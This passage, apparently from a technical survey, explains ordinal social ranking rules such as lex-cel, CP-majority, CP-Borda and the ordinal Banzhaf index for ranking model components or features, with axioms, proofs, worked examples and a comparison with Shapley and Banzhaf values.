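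The *L(1)* rule takes the size of coalitions into account. Algaba, Moretti and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographic solutions for coalitional rankings*, defined it and applied it to the attackers and other players of the football club Paris Saint-Germain. Like lex-cel, it goes through the classes from the top, but within each class it counts coalitions of each size separately and compares the smallest size first. Aleandri and colleagues give a case with four components in which this matters:

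{i, jk, jl} ≻ {j, ik, il} ≻ {all others}

Lex-cel ranks j above i because j belongs to two coalitions in the top class and i to only one, while L(1) ranks i above j because i reaches the top class alone. Aleandri and colleagues defend the preference for small coalitions with an example from politics, where large alliances are harder to form and hold together. An engineer who has to pay for every feature might prefer small coalitions for a similar reason. Algaba and colleagues also define a milder rule, L(2), which compares the total counts in a class first and considers size only when those are equal, so here it agrees with lex-cel.

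*Plurality* uses only the top class and picks the components that belong to the most coalitions in it, so it returns a set of winners and not a full ranking. Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti (2025), in *Mill's canons meet social ranking*, derive it from John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century rules for finding causes. According to Mill's method of agreement, if all cases of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause. Their example has three firms that release chemicals into a river. Firm 1's emissions kill the fish if combined with those of firm 2 or firm 3, but the emissions of firms 2 and 3 together stay below the lethal level. The lethal coalitions are therefore 12, 13 and 123, which also form the top class in the feature example. Plurality picks firm 1 because it is the only firm in all three.

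Suzuki and colleagues prove that plurality is the only rule for choosing winners that meets three conditions. First, if some components belong to every top-class coalition, those components and no others win. Second, a winner still wins if a coalition that doesn't contain it moves down the ranking. Third, if some of the coalitions in a class move to another class, and two components appear in equally many of them, the choice between those two components stays the same.

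Under plurality, a component that improves every coalition it joins always wins. This has been presented as a further advantage over lex-cel, but that is questionable, because two such components tie even when one is plainly better. Suppose components 1 and 2 score 10 together, component 2 scores 7 alone, component 1 scores 3 alone, and the empty coalition scores 0. Both improve every coalition they join, so plurality picks both. Lex-cel breaks the tie using the lower classes and ranks component 2 first. Plurality is also uninformative whenever the full set is the only coalition in the top class, since every component then wins.

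### Four axioms that determine lex-cel

One way to judge a rule is to ask which general conditions, or axioms, single it out. Aleandri and colleagues prove that lex-cel is the only social ranking rule that satisfies these four:

- *Symmetry*: if replacing i by j never changes a coalition's place, i and j tie.
- *Strict desirability*: if replacing j by i never makes a coalition worse and makes at least one better, i ranks strictly above j.
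- *Coalitional anonymity*: the comparison of i and j depends only on the places of the coalitions that contain exactly one of them. It makes no difference who else is in those coalitions, or how many others there are.
- *Independence from the worst set*: if i ranks strictly above j, it still does after someone splits the worst class into finer classes.

The first two are hard to object to, and the Shapley value satisfies both. The other two give lex-cel its character.

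Gourvès and colleagues illustrate coalitional anonymity with two score functions. In the first, the higher class contains ik and jk, and the lower class contains i alone and j alone. Nothing distinguishes i from j, so they tie. In the second, the higher class contains i alone and jk, and the lower class contains j alone and ik. Each component still has one coalition in each class, so coalitional anonymity requires another tie. L(1) would rank i first because i is in the higher class without another component. The axiom therefore excludes L(1) and any other rule in which a coalition's size affects its weight. It also excludes rules that compare each coalition containing i with the same coalition after j replaces i, and count how often each does better.

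Gourvès and colleagues defend the axiom for choosing features when nobody has fixed in advance how many to keep. They argue that the size of the coalitions that reach a given performance shouldn't matter in that case. The argument is weaker when features are expensive or there is room for only a few.

Algaba and colleagues illustrate independence from the worst set with the order ik ≻ jk ≻ {i, j}, where i alone and j alone tie in the worst class. A rule that ranks i first here must still do so if j alone turns out to score higher than i alone. Dual lex-cel fails this condition because it would then move j ahead. In practice, the axiom makes it safe to leave poor coalitions unsorted. They suggest that a club could place combinations of players that have hardly ever played together in the worst class. Learning more about these combinations could then break a tie between two players but not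 reverse a strict ranking, provided that they all still rank below every other combination.

This axiom looks mild because it mentions only the worst class, but it has a large effect, as the proof of the theorem makes clear. Suppose that i and j have equal counts in every class above class s, and that i has a higher count in s. The argument runs as follows:

1. Merge all classes below s into a single worst class.
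2. Rearrange i's coalitions so that, as far as possible, each one is in the same class as the corresponding coalition with j in i's place. Coalitional anonymity says that this doesn't change how i and j compare.
3. The only coalitions left unmatched are i's extra ones in class s, and their counterparts with j are in the worst class. Replacing j by i now never hurts and sometimes helps, so by strict desirability i ranks above j.
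4. Split the merged class back into the original ones. By independence from the worst set, i stays ahead.

The lower classes can't affect the result, because the proof merges them all before comparing i with j. If i and j have equal counts in every class, the same kind of rearrangement matches all their coalitions, so they tie by symmetry.

All four axioms are needed to single out lex-cel. Without independence from the worst set, dual lex-cel would also qualify, and without coalitional anonymity, L(1) would too. Without symmetry, a rule could break lex-cel's ties alphabetically. Without strict desirability, a rule could reverse lex-cel and prefer the component with the lower count.

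Earlier characterizations used other axioms. In the 2017 working paper, Bernardi and colleagues' first axiom required that components tie if they have equal counts in every class. The second required that a tie break in favour of a component if one of its coalitions improves, and the third was independence from the worst set. According to Algaba and colleagues, the version published in 2019 replaced the first axiom with neutrality (components' names don't matter) and coalitional anonymity.

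### When lex-cel reduces to leave-one-out

Gourvès and colleagues state that lex-cel gives exactly the same order as leave-one-out if the score function is monotone and no two components leave the same score when removed. In that case, lex-cel loses the advantage that social ranking rules appear to have over leave-one-out from taking the whole coalitional ranking as input.

The proof is short. Write N for the full set, take two components i and j, and suppose that the set without j scores higher than the set without i:

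v(N without j) > v(N without i)

Every coalition that contains i but not j is a subset of N without j, so it scores at most v(N without j) because the score function is monotone. Likewise, every coalition that contains j but not i scores at most v(N without i), which is lower.

Lex-cel compares i and j class by class, starting from the top. In the classes above the score v(N without j), any coalition that contains i or j contains both, so the counts are equal. In the class at v(N without j), at least one coalition, N without j, contains i but not j, and none contains j but not i. Lex-cel therefore ranks i above j. Leave-one-out does the same, because removing i lowers the score more than removing j does.

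The argument works for each pair separately, so a tie elsewhere doesn't affect it. In the three-feature example, the scores after the three removals are enough to put feature 1 first, and only features 2 and 3 need further comparison.

L(1) reduces to leave-one-out under the same conditions, because in the class where the two components first differ, i has at least as many coalitions of every size as j, and more of at least one size. With monotone scores, the worst coalition that contains i but not j is i alone, so dual lex-cel gives the order of the solo scores if these are all different. When scores are monotone and fine-grained, lex-cel and its dual therefore give the same orders as leave-one-out and solo scores, respectively.

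Finding the order takes only n evaluations, although it seemed to require 2ⁿ. Gourvès and colleagues present this result as a way to approximate lex-cel, and they test both the approximation and lex-cel in their experiments with SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value.

The result is a serious problem, however, for anyone who chose lex-cel to use all the coalitions. Lex-cel ignores coalition size by design, but monotone scores put the largest coalitions at the top, so the comparisons end with those coalitions. The ranking then has the known weaknesses of leave-one-out, including its treatment of duplicates and its sensitivity to noise.

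When no coalitions tie, the four axioms don't favour lex-cel over its dual. The worst class then contains a single coalition, so there is nothing to split and independence from the worst set has no effect. Dual lex-cel therefore satisfies all four axioms too. Bernardi and colleagues noticed a similar problem with their own axioms, which they say play no role when the coalitional ranking has no ties. One can still justify lex-cel by requiring a rule to satisfy the axioms on both tied and untied rankings.

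If the scores aren't monotone, the best coalition with i but not j may be much smaller than the full set without j, so a handful of removals no longer reveals it. When there are no ties, a single coalition still decides each comparison, even if an engineer has evaluated a million of them. It is the best coalition that contains exactly one of the two components. Half of all coalitions contain exactly one, so if every order of the coalitions were equally likely, the deciding coalition would on average be about second in the ranking.

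### How ties bring the other coalitions back

Lex-cel draws on more of the coalitional ranking when removing either of two components leaves the same score. The case where removal makes no difference at all is common, because large models often contain redundant parts. Suppose that three features have these accuracies:

| Coalition | abc | bc | ac | ab | a | b | c | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
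| Three decimals | 0.924 | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.920 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Two decimals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Feature a is nearly sufficient alone, while b and c are useful only together or with a. At three decimals, the scores are monotone and removing each feature leaves a different score, so lex-cel gives the same order as leave-one-out. That order is c, b, a, and it depends on differences of a tenth of a percentage point each. The Banzhaf values are about 0.32 for a and 0.11 each for b and c.

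When scores are rounded to two decimals, the top class contains five coalitions. Feature a belongs to four of them and b and c to three each, so lex-cel now ranks a first. Leave-one-out gives all three features a value of zero. The lex-cel ranking reflects a difference that leave-one-out misses, which is that a reaches the top class on its own while b needs a or c.

When there are only two classes, as in the rounded table, there is one gap between scores, so lex-cel always gives the same order as the Banzhaf value. Dual lex-cel also gives this order, because every component belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, and the one with the most in the top class has the fewest in the bottom class. The influence of the remaining coalitions depends on how many different scores there are. When the only scores are pass and fail, every coalition that contains exactly one of two components counts equally in comparing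 them. Exact ties are rare with a score such as log-loss, which can take almost any value, so a single coalition usually determines which component ranks higher.

Accuracy lies in between. On a test set of 50 cases, it can take at most 51 values, so with twenty components, the million or so coalitions average more than 20,000 per value. On a test set of 50,000 cases, the same models would tie much less often, and the lex-cel ranking could move closer to leave-one-out as the measurements improved.

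An analyst can also create ties deliberately by rounding or by treating small differences as equal. Rounding can change the ranking because it merges classes, and in the example it moved feature a from last place to first. Anyone using lex-cel on fine-grained scores therefore has to decide, before looking at the ranking, how large a difference should count. Even then, rounding to two decimals would put coalitions scoring 0.9149 and 0.9151 in different classes, while 0.9151 and 0.9249 would tie.

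### The cost of an exact ranking

When the leave-one-out shortcut doesn't apply, the simplest way to compute lex-cel is to score all 2ⁿ coalitions, sort them and count. Sorting and counting are quick compared with training models, which at one second per coalition would take about twelve days for twenty components and 34 years for thirty. Coalitions of ensemble members are much quicker to score, but their number still doubles with each new member.

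Fritz and Moretti look for a more compact method for monotone rankings, in which adding components never moves a coalition down. This property lets them describe everything at or above a given class by listing only the *minimal coalitions*, those that drop below the class if they lose any member. In the three-feature example, the minimal coalitions for a score of 10 are 12 and 13, and those for a score of at least 7 are 2 and 3. They also argue that people may find it easier to name the groups just sufficient for a purpose than to rank every possible group.

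The counts follow from these lists by inclusion–exclusion, a standard way to count the members of overlapping sets. For component i and a given list:

count(i) = Σ (−1)^(|L| − 1) × 2^(n − u)

The sum runs over every non-empty selection L of minimal coalitions from the list, where |L| is the number of coalitions selected and u is the number of distinct components among i and the members of those coalitions. For feature 1 and a score of 10, selecting 12 gives 2^(3 − 2) = 2, and selecting 13 also gives 2. Selecting both covers all three features, so that term is −2^(3 − 3) = −1. The total is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, which matches the count in the top class. The same sum for a score of at least 7 is also 3, so feature 1 has 3 − 3 = 0 coalitions in the middle class.

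This saves a lot of counting when the lists are short. With thirty components and five minimal coalitions, the sum has 31 terms, while there are more than a billion coalitions. But finding the minimal coalitions first may require many evaluations.

When there are many minimal coalitions, the method is much slower than listing every coalition. Their number is largest when they are all the coalitions of half the components. For ten components that makes 252, and the sum has about 2²⁵² terms, whereas listing every coalition takes only 1,024 steps. Fritz and Moretti leave out minimal coalitions that become redundant once i joins, which lowers the worst case to about 2¹²⁶ terms. They also calculate only the difference between two components' counts, which lowers it to about 2⁷¹. They describe their worst-case running times as a marginal improvement on the original method. From six components onwards,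 even their fastest version has a worse worst case than listing every coalition.

There would be no reason to keep track of coalition sizes if lex-cel and L(1) nearly always agreed on monotone rankings. An exhaustive search found no disagreements for four or fewer components. The test for five and six components used random monotone rankings with up to three classes, 5,000 for each combination of class sizes. The rules disagreed on fewer than 10% of pairs, where L(1) either broke a tie left by lex-cel or reversed its order. Disagreements became more frequent with more components.

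In one of their examples with five components, lex-cel and L(1) rank components 1 and 2 in opposite orders. The minimal coalitions in the top class are 13, 234, 235 and 245. The second class contains only 23, and all remaining coalitions are in the third. Removing any single component from the full set leaves a coalition in the top class, so leave-one-out scores all five components zero. Lex-cel separates most of them by their top-class counts, which are 11 for component 3, 9 for components 1 and 2, and 8 for components 4 and 5. It ranks 2 above 1 because 2, unlike 1, belongs to the coalition in the second class. L(1) ranks 1 above 2 because 13 is the only pair in the top class.

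## Rules that count swaps and rules that count improvements

Lex-cel can decide a comparison based on a single coalition. Other rules count the results of many small experiments, in which one component replaces another or joins a coalition.

*CP-majority* counts replacements. CP stands for *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". Haret, Khani and colleagues (2018), in *Ceteris Paribus Majority for Social Ranking*, proposed the rule for cases such as choosing which of two researchers deserves an award when only the results of research teams are known. To compare i with j, one takes every coalition S that contains neither of them and checks whether S does better with i or with j:

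d(i, j) = the number of coalitions S for which S ∪ {i} ranks above S ∪ {j}

Component i ranks at least as high as j if d(i, j) is at least d(j, i).

In the three-feature example, all three features tie under CP-majority. Feature 2 alone beats feature 1 alone by 7 to 0, but when feature 3 is present, feature 1 does better, by 10 to 7. Features 1 and 2 each win one swap, so they tie, and features 1 and 3 tie for the same reason. Features 2 and 3 are duplicates, so swapping them never changes the score. In the manager example, employee 3 wins both swaps against each colleague. Employees 1 and 2 win one swap each against each other, and they tie because CP-majority gives the two swaps equal weight.

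CP-majority uses the same swaps as the difference formula for semivalues but keeps only the sign of each change in score, so a gain of 0.1 points counts as much as a gain of 40.

### Coalitions as voters

Haret and colleagues compare the rule to an election in which each coalition S is a voter choosing between i and j. The electorate is unusual because a component can be a candidate in one comparison and part of a voter in the next.

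The analogy allows them to adapt a theorem about majority voting that Kenneth May published in 1952. They prove that CP-majority is the only rule for comparing two given components that satisfies three conditions:

- *Equality of coalitions*: only the number of swaps that each component wins matters. A swap in an empty coalition counts as much as one in a large coalition.
- *Neutrality*: reversing the result of every swap between i and j reverses their ranking.
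- *Positive responsiveness*: if i ranks at least as high as j, and one swap then changes in i's favour, from a loss to a tie or from a tie to a win, i ranks strictly higher.

If i and j win equally many swaps, reversing all the results leaves both totals the same. By the first condition their ranking can't change, but by the second it must reverse, so they tie. If i wins more swaps, changing its surplus wins to ties makes the two components tie overall. Restoring one of those wins puts i ahead by the third condition, and restoring the rest keeps it there.

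Counting the winners of swaps can nevertheless contradict an order that holds on every scale. With four components, eight coalitions contain exactly one of i and j. Suppose that, among these eight, i's coalitions rank 1st, 3rd, 5th and 7th, and j's rank 2nd, 4th, 6th and 8th. Component i's best coalition ranks above j's best, its second best above j's second best, and so on, so i has the higher Banzhaf value under any increasing rescaling. Now suppose that replacing i with j turns the 1st coalition into the 8th, the 3rd into the 2nd, the 5th into the 4th and the 7th into the 6th. Component j wins three of the four swaps, so CP-majority ranks it first. The coalitional ranking shows how far apart the 1st and 8th places are, but CP-majority does not use this information.

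### How the majorities can form a cycle

The theorem covers two components at a time. With three or more, the pairwise results need not fit together into a ranking.

Ties cause the mildest form of this problem. In the accuracy table used to illustrate rounding, feature a does far better alone than b or c, but at three decimals the pair bc scores slightly higher than ac or ab. Feature a wins one swap and loses one against each of the others, so it ties with both. But c beats b, because their solo scores are equal and ac scores slightly higher than ab. No ranking can tie feature a with both b and c while placing c above b.

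With three components, each pair has only two swaps, one with the third component absent and one with it present. To beat j, component i must win at least one of them and lose neither. So if 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3, then 1 also beats 3, and the three cannot form a cycle.

With four components, strict cycles are possible. Suppose that the full set and all the coalitions of three tie at the top, followed by the others in this order, with the empty coalition last:

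34, 14, 24, 23, 12, 13, 1, 2, 3, 4

This ranking is monotone. The swaps among components 1, 2 and 3 are:

| Components | Alone | With 4 | With the other one of 1, 2 and 3 | With both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 ≻ 2 | 14 ≻ 24 | 23 ≻ 13 | tie | 1 wins 2–1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 ≻ 3 | 34 ≻ 24 | 12 ≻ 13 | tie | 2 wins 2–1 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 ≻ 3 | 34 ≻ 14 | 23 ≻ 12 | tie | 3 wins 2–1 |

So 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Each column of swaps is consistent by itself. When the components are alone, the order is 1, 2, 3. With component 4 present it is 3, 1, 2, and in the next column it is 2, 3, 1. These orders are the three ballots in Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, in which every candidate loses to another by two votes to one.

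Banzhaf values can't form such a cycle because the differences between them add up. The lead of 1 over 3 is the lead of 1 over 2 plus the lead of 2 over 3. The signs of the differences don't add up in this way.

Monotone scores don't prevent cycles either. Haret and colleagues point out that every swap compares two coalitions of the same size. Neither contains the other, so monotonicity implies nothing about which is better.

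Haret and colleagues prove that CP-majority has no cycles if the coalitional ranking has no ties and is *single-peaked*. A ranking is single-peaked if one can arrange the components along a line so that, of any three, the middle one never comes last in any column like those above. The cycle breaks this condition because components 1, 2 and 3 each come last in one column, so none of them can be the middle one. Haret and colleagues motivate the condition with political parties on a policy scale, where a party might contribute less to a coalition the further its position is from the coalition's. It is harder to see what the line would be for input features or attention heads.

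### Repairs borrowed from voting

Because of the cycles, the R package socialranking provides CP-majority only for comparing pairs. To rank all the components, it offers two methods adapted from voting theory. The *Copeland-like method* scores a component by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. The *Kramer–Simpson-like method* scores a component by the largest number of swaps that any single rival wins against it, and a lower score is better.

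In the cyclic example, component 4 beats each of the others 2–1, even though it is the worst component on its own. Its Copeland score is 3, while components 1, 2 and 3 each have one win and two losses and score −1. The Kramer–Simpson-like method also ranks component 4 first, because no other component wins more than one swap against it, while components 1, 2 and 3 each lose two swaps to at least one other component. Both methods therefore tie components 1, 2 and 3, which form the cycle, below component 4.

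The Copeland and Kramer–Simpson-like methods give different rankings in the accuracy example. The Copeland scores are 1 for c, 0 for a and −1 for b. Under the Kramer–Simpson-like method, all three features tie because each feature's worst result against a single rival is one lost swap.

The Copeland score ignores whether a component beats a rival narrowly or in every swap. Ruellé, Moretti and Öztürk (2026), in *A Ceteris Paribus Borda Solution to the Social Ranking Problem*, use these margins. Their *CP-Borda* rule ranks components by the score

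β(i) = Σ [ d(i, j) − d(j, i) ], summed over every other component j

This rule adapts Jean-Charles de Borda's voting rule, which gives candidates points for each rival they beat on each ballot. The scores always produce a ranking without cycles, and they add up to zero because each win for one component is a loss for another.

Ruellé and colleagues prove that CP-Borda is the only social ranking rule with four properties:

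- *Neutrality*: relabelling the components only relabels the result.
- *Separability*: suppose that one set of coalitions ranks i at least as high as j, and so does another. Then the two sets together also rank i at least as high as j, provided that combining them creates no new swaps.
- *Desirability*: if i loses no swap against j, it ranks at least as high, and if it also wins at least one, it ranks strictly higher.
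- *Cancellation*: if the two components in every pair win equally many swaps against each other, all components tie.

CP-majority also has the first, third and fourth properties, and Ruellé and colleagues note that it has the second if results don't have to be rankings. So the theorem singles out CP-Borda only by requiring a result without cycles.

The cost is that a component can beat every rival and still not rank first. In an example by Ruellé and colleagues with five components, eight swaps separate each pair:

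| Component | Swaps won and lost | CP-Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–3 against 2; 7–1 against each of 3, 4 and 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 3–5 against 1; 8–0 against each of 3, 4 and 5 | 22 |
| 3 | 1–7 against 1; 0–8 against 2; 8–0 against each of 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1–7 against 1; 0–8 against each of 2 and 3; 8–0 against 5 | −14 |
| 5 | 1–7 against 1; 0–8 against each of 2, 3 and 4 | −30 |

Component 1 beats all the others, but component 2 ranks first because it beats the weak components by larger margins. For an engineer choosing between the two for a single slot, component 1's 5–3 win over component 2 seems more relevant than how each does against component 5. Both the Copeland-like and the Kramer–Simpson-like methods put component 1 first.

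CP-Borda never ranks a component first if it loses to every rival. Such a component has a negative score, and since the scores add up to zero, some other component must have a positive one.

### A Borda rule based on places in the ranking

A second adaptation of Borda's rule doesn't use swaps. In *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* (2026), Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé score each coalition by the number of equivalence classes below it. A component's score is the sum of the scores of the coalitions that contain it.

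In the three-feature example, coalitions in the top class get 2 points, those in the middle class 1 and those in the bottom class 0. Feature 1 belongs to three coalitions in the top class and one in the bottom class, so it scores 6 points. Features 2 and 3 each belong to two in the top class and two in the middle class, so they also score 6 each. All three features tie, as they do under the Shapley and Banzhaf values when the middle score is halfway between the other two.

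Suzuki and colleagues prove that the Borda rule always gives the same order as the Banzhaf value of the coalitions' points. Using it amounts to assuming that all neighbouring classes are equally far apart, whereas lex-cel matches the Banzhaf order for a scale with very large gaps at the top. Unlike CP-majority, the Borda rule can't produce cycles or contradict an order that holds on every scale, because it always agrees with the Banzhaf value on one scale. In the cyclic example, it gives component 4 a score of 72 and the others 68 each.

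Assuming equal gaps makes the result depend on coalitions irrelevant to the comparison. Suppose the empty coalition in the three-feature example rises slightly, to a new class between feature 1 alone and the middle class. The four classes are now worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Feature 1 gets 9 points and the others get 10 each, so features 2 and 3 move ahead, although only the empty coalition's score has changed. Lex-cel and CP-majority give the same results as before.

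Suzuki and colleagues also consider counting the coalitions below a given coalition instead of the classes below it, or subtracting the number of coalitions above it from the number below. A fourth version counts the swaps of neighbouring coalitions needed to move all of a component's coalitions to the top. When every coalition is ranked without ties, all four versions rank the components in the same order.

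They can disagree in other cases. In one of the paper's examples, three researchers publish in journals of different quality. Bob has more papers than Alice in the best journal, but also more in the worst. He ranks first if one counts the classes below each paper, because papers in the worst journal earn nothing. If one subtracts the number of papers above, his papers in the worst journal count against him and Alice ranks first.

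Suzuki and colleagues favour counting classes because only this version of the four meets a consistency condition. If the rule puts i at least as high as j under each of two coalitional rankings with the same number of classes, merging the rankings class by class must not reverse that order. They prove that it is the only rule that satisfies this condition and four others: neutrality, agreement with the exchange-counting version on untied rankings, indifference to extra coalitions in the worst class, and continuity. Continuity here means that moving a single coalition to a neighbouring class cannot completely reverse the order of two components.

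### The ordinal Banzhaf index

Instead of asking which of two components is the better addition to a coalition, one can ask whether each is a good addition at all. Khani, Moretti and Öztürk (2019), in *An Ordinal Banzhaf Index for Social Ranking*, define a component's *ordinal Banzhaf index* as the number of coalitions it improves minus the number it worsens:

index(i) = (number of S with S ∪ {i} ≻ S) − (number of S with S ≻ S ∪ {i})

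In the three-feature example, feature 1 improves every coalition except the empty one, so its index is 3. Feature 2 improves the empty coalition and feature 1 alone, but changes nothing when feature 3 is present, so its index is 2. Feature 3's index is also 2, so the index ranks feature 1 first, as lex-cel does. In the manager's example, the index is 4 for employee 3 and 2 for employee 2. It is 0 for employee 1, because adding employee 1 to either colleague alone makes the team worse. The index therefore ranks employee 2 above employee 1, while CP-majority ties them.

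Khani and colleagues characterize the index with conditions similar to those for CP-majority. The result may depend only on how many coalitions each component improves or worsens, and not on which ones. Relabelling the components must change only the labels in the result. Suppose i ranks at least as high as j. If a coalition that i worsened becomes one that i improves, and the effects of all other additions stay the same, i must then rank strictly above j. The theorem applies to coalitional rankings without ties, so it does not cover the three-feature example.

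A serious weakness of the index is that it cannot distinguish between components when the scores are strictly monotone, meaning that adding any component to any coalition raises the score. Each component can join 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions and improves all of them, so all components tie with an index of 2ⁿ⁻¹, however unequal their contributions are.

In the accuracy example, the index is 4 for feature a and 3 for each of b and c, because adding b or c to the empty coalition doesn't change the accuracy. If b and c each scored 0.501 alone instead of 0.500, every addition would improve accuracy and all three features would have an index of 4, even though a alone would still score 0.920.

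If the scores are monotone but some additions leave them unchanged, the index is 2ⁿ⁻¹ minus the number of coalitions to which the component adds nothing. It then measures how often a component helps, regardless of how much. This penalises duplicates, because a feature with an exact copy adds nothing to the coalitions that contain the copy. Those are half of the coalitions it can join, so its index is at most 2ⁿ⁻². A feature that raises every score slightly has an index of 2ⁿ⁻¹, twice that maximum. The index is more informative when some components lower the score, as mislabelled training data can.

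When scores aren't monotone, the index can contradict the cardinal Banzhaf value on every scale. Khani and colleagues give this ranking:

123 ≻ 12 ≻ 1 ≻ 23 ≻ 3 ≻ 13 ≻ 2 ≻ ∅

Component 1 has a higher Banzhaf value than component 2 for any scores that fit this order, because 1 ranks above 23 and 13 ranks above 2. But component 2 improves all four coalitions it can join, so its index is 4. Component 1 has an index of 2 because it improves three coalitions and worsens one, since 3 does better alone than with 1. The two components tie under CP-majority because each wins one swap.

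### Swaps and additions

Khani and colleagues show that CP-majority and the ordinal Banzhaf index both belong to a family of weighted majority rules. The connection is easiest to see when there are no ties. For each S without i and j, four additions affect the comparison: i and j can each join S, and each can join after the other. If S ranks below both S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j}, then i and j both improve it, and this has no effect on the difference between their indices. The same is true if S ranks above both. Only if S lies between them does one component improve it while the other worsens it. The coalition S ∪ {i, j} works in the same way, which gives:

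index(i) − index(j) = 2 × Σ (± the number of the coalitions S and S ∪ {i, j} that lie between S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j})

The sign is positive if i wins the swap and negative if j does. Under CP-majority every swap has a weight of 1, while here the weight is 0, 1 or 2. With strictly monotone scores, S ranks below both coalitions in the swap and S ∪ {i, j} ranks above them, so every weight is 0 and all components tie.

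The different weights can reverse a result. In an example by Khani and colleagues with four components, component 1 wins three of its four swaps against component 2 but has the lower index, −4 compared with −2. Two of component 1's wins have zero weight because nothing lies between the coalitions in the swap, and the third has a weight of 1. Component 2's only win has a weight of 2, since adding 2 to the pair 34 improves it and adding 1 makes it worse.

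CP-majority is useful for choosing between two candidates for the same place, such as two models considered for the last slot in an ensemble. It doesn't show whether either is worth including, because a component that harms every coalition still beats one that harms them more. A negative ordinal Banzhaf index, by contrast, shows that a component worsens more coalitions than it improves.

The two rules also need different data. CP-majority compares only coalitions of equal size, so a judge never has to decide whether a team of three did better than a team of four. It doesn't use the empty coalition or the full set. The ordinal Banzhaf index compares coalitions that differ by one member, and according to the 2023 review *Social Ranking Problems at the Interplay between Social Choice Theory and Coalitional Games*, the empty coalition and the full set both matter for it. Someone therefore has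 to decide how a model with no features or no training data performs.

The number of comparisons also matters if a person or a language model has to judge each one separately. Comparing two of ten components takes 256 swaps under CP-majority and 1,024 additions under the index. Ranking all ten takes 11,520 swaps under CP-majority or the repairs based on it, but only 5,120 additions under the index, because the same additions can be used to compare a component with every other.

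## How the axioms compare with those of Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out

Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from a theorem. Shapley proved that it is the only way of assigning numbers to components that meets four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score of the full set minus that of the empty coalition.
- *Symmetry*: if replacing i by j never changes a coalition's score, i and j get the same value.
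- *Null player*: a component that never changes the score of a coalition it joins gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if one score function is the sum of two others, each component's value is the sum of its values under those two.

The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out satisfy all of these axioms except efficiency. Symmetry carries over to coalitional rankings unchanged, because it depends only on which coalitions tie. The other three axioms refer to amounts, which a ranking doesn't contain.

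### No total and no zero

Shapley's efficiency axiom has no ordinal counterpart, because a ranking has no total to share out. A company that knows only how its data suppliers rank can't work out how to divide a million dollars among them.

Efficiency does not constrain how components are ranked, because adding the same amount to every value can produce any total without changing the order. Gourvès and colleagues do this in their fast approximation of lex-cel, which starts from the leave-one-out values and divides the shortfall from the full score equally among the features. In the three-feature example, the leave-one-out values are 3, 0 and 0, which total 7 less than the full score of 10. Adding 7/3 to each gives about 5.3, 2.3 and 2.3. This violates the null player axiom, since a feature that does nothing would also receive a share.

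Only part of the null player axiom carries over to rankings. A coalitional ranking still shows which components are null, because adding one never moves a coalition to another class. But a ranking of components has no zero at which to place them, so even the last component may be useful, and even the first may be harmful. Of the social ranking rules described so far, only the ordinal Banzhaf index has a meaningful zero. It gives null components a score of 0 and mostly harmful ones a negative score.

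One way to restore a zero point is to add a dummy, such as a column with the same value in every row, and see which components rank above it. Each coalition then ties with the same coalition plus the dummy, which doubles every count in lex-cel and CP-majority, so the other components keep their order. A component that sometimes improves a coalition and never worsens one is strictly more desirable than the dummy, so any rule that satisfies strict desirability ranks it higher.

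Whether a component that helps some coalitions and hurts others ranks above a dummy depends on the rule. To rank component i against a dummy d, CP-majority compares S ∪ {i} with S ∪ {d} for each coalition S that contains neither. Since S ∪ {d} ties with S, i beats d exactly when i's ordinal Banzhaf index is positive. In the manager's example, employee 1 has an index of 0, so CP-majority ties employee 1 with a dummy. Lex-cel ranks employee 1 higher than the dummy because the best team includes all three employees. Whenever the full set is alone in the top class, lex-cel ranks every component above the dummy, even one that worsens every other coalition it joins.

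*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* points out that Shapley values can give irrelevant features nonzero importance. The original null player axiom doesn't prevent this, because a feature that merely correlates with a useful one improves the coalitions that lack the useful one, so it isn't a null player. Ordinal rules have the same problem, because the feature also moves those coalitions up the ranking.

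### Ten methods compared

Strict desirability ranks i above j if i wins some swaps and loses none. It is not one of Shapley's axioms, but it applies to both cardinal and ordinal methods.

| Method | Order unchanged by rescaling | Symmetry | Strict desirability | No cycles | Coalitions that can affect the comparison of i and j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | All with exactly one of the two |
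| Banzhaf | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | All with exactly one of the two |
| Leave-one-out | Yes | Yes | No, can tie | Yes | Only N without i and N without j |
| Lex-cel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All with exactly one, best classes first |
| Dual lex-cel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All with exactly one, worst classes first |
| L(1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All with exactly one, best classes first, then smallest coalitions |
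| CP-majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | All with exactly one, through swaps |
| CP-Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All except N and ∅ |
| Borda rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| Ordinal Banzhaf | Yes | Yes | No, can tie | Yes | All |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values satisfy strict desirability because, as Doignon and colleagues show, they give every swap a positive weight. Leave-one-out can violate it because it gives weight to only one swap. In the accuracy example rounded to two decimals, feature a is strictly more desirable than b, because a alone scores higher than b alone and ac ties with bc. Leave-one-out compares only ac with bc, so it ranks a and b equally.

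The ordinal Banzhaf index fails strict desirability in different cases from leave-one-out, since it ties all components whenever the scores are strictly monotone. Neither method reverses the order that strict desirability requires, because if replacing j with i never lowers a coalition's score, then the full set N scores at least as high without j as without i, and i improves every coalition that j improves.

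The methods also differ in which coalitions they treat as interchangeable. The Banzhaf value compares the total score of the coalitions that contain i but not j with the total for those that contain j but not i, so swapping scores within either group doesn't change the result. Lex-cel has an ordinal version of this property, called coalitional anonymity. The Shapley value treats coalitions as interchangeable only if they are the same size, as does L(1).

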